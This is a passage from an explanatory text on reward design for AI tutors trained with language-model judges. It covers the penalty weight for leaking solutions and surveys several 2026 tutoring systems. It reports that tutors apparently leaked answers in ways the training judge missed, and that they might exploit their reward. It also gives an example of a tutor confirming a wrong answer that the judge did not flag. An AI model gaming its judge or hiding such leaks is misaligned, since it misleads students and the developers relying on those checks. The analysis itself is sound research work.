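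At λ = 1 or above, a tutor should never gain by giving away the solution, since a rejected conversation can't earn more than zero (apart from small rewards for format). Yet the tutors with λ = 1.0 and 1.25 still leaked the solution in 15% to 18% of conversations, more than the one with λ = 0.75. Too small a weight can't explain this. The tutors may not have finished learning, or they may have learned to leak in ways that the training judge missed and the second judge caught. The results also don't change steadily with λ, so a designer shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small differences between neighbouring weights.

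Rewarding only the judge's approval didn't work well either. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed r_sol from a version of the reward, the tutor leaked only 3.4% of solutions, but its students gained 7.6 points, less than students gained with the untrained tutor.

One conversation, presented as an example of good guidance, shows what a judge can miss. The problem is to find the answer someone should have got on a calculator after pressing the square-root key instead of the square key and getting 9. The number entered was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor works out that the number was 9², has the student calculate 81, and says that 81 is the correct answer. It then adds that it isn't giving the answer away and asks for the answer again. The judge's instructions cover leaks and style, but not whether the tutor's statements are true. The r_sol term would lower the reward for such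 a mistake only if it led to wrong solutions from the student.

The measured gain may not be learning, because the student can look back at the conversation while it writes its solutions and never faces a new problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that a proper test would later check whether students could apply what they had learned. If the tutor's reward included that later success, the tutor would have less reason to give away the answer, even without a penalty. So λ partly stands for the value of future learning, just as the teaching weight in the kitchen stood for the value of future cups of coffee. The researchers tested no real students and advise caution before using such a tutor with them, partly because it might exploit its reward.

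### Conditions instead of prices

Some tutors from 2026 earn the reward only if they teach well, so a student's success can't make up for a leaked answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a language-model judge checks two conditions. The tutor must not make a false claim or confirm a student's mistake, and it must not give away the solution, either word for word or by making the remaining work trivial. If a conversation fails either condition, the tutor gets a fixed penalty. Otherwise, its reward depends on how much of the possible improvement the student achieves. For example, a student who goes from 25% to 70% gains 45 of the 75 points available, or 0.6. The calculator conversation would fail the first condition if the judge noticed that 81 was wrong.

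*PEARL* (2026) uses a language-model judge to score a tutor on eight criteria, including accuracy, not giving away answers, adapting to the student and emotional support. The tutor gets no reward for these if the tutoring is incomplete, much as the robot arm gets no bonus unless it reaches its goal. Rewarding many qualities makes it harder for the tutor to neglect one completely, but also makes the reward depend more on the judge.

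*Sherpa* (2026) rewards the teacher for the student's improvement. It measures the student's unaided performance by running the same student model without the tutoring history. It also keeps rejected turns out of the student's context, so the teacher gets no credit for any improvement those turns might have produced. Subtracting the unaided score would not by itself discourage leaks, because it lowers the reward for every lesson on a given problem by the same amount.

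All these rewards depend on how closely the simulated student resembles a real one. *StudentSim* (2026) addresses this in chess by training a model to imitate how students respond to guidance, then using it to reward a tutor. This tutor did better than both a tutor trained without reinforcement learning and one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and the improvement also appeared in a study with people. The researchers call this a proof of concept. Their reward also included two scores for the tutor's explanation, so the more realistic student may not account for all the improvement.
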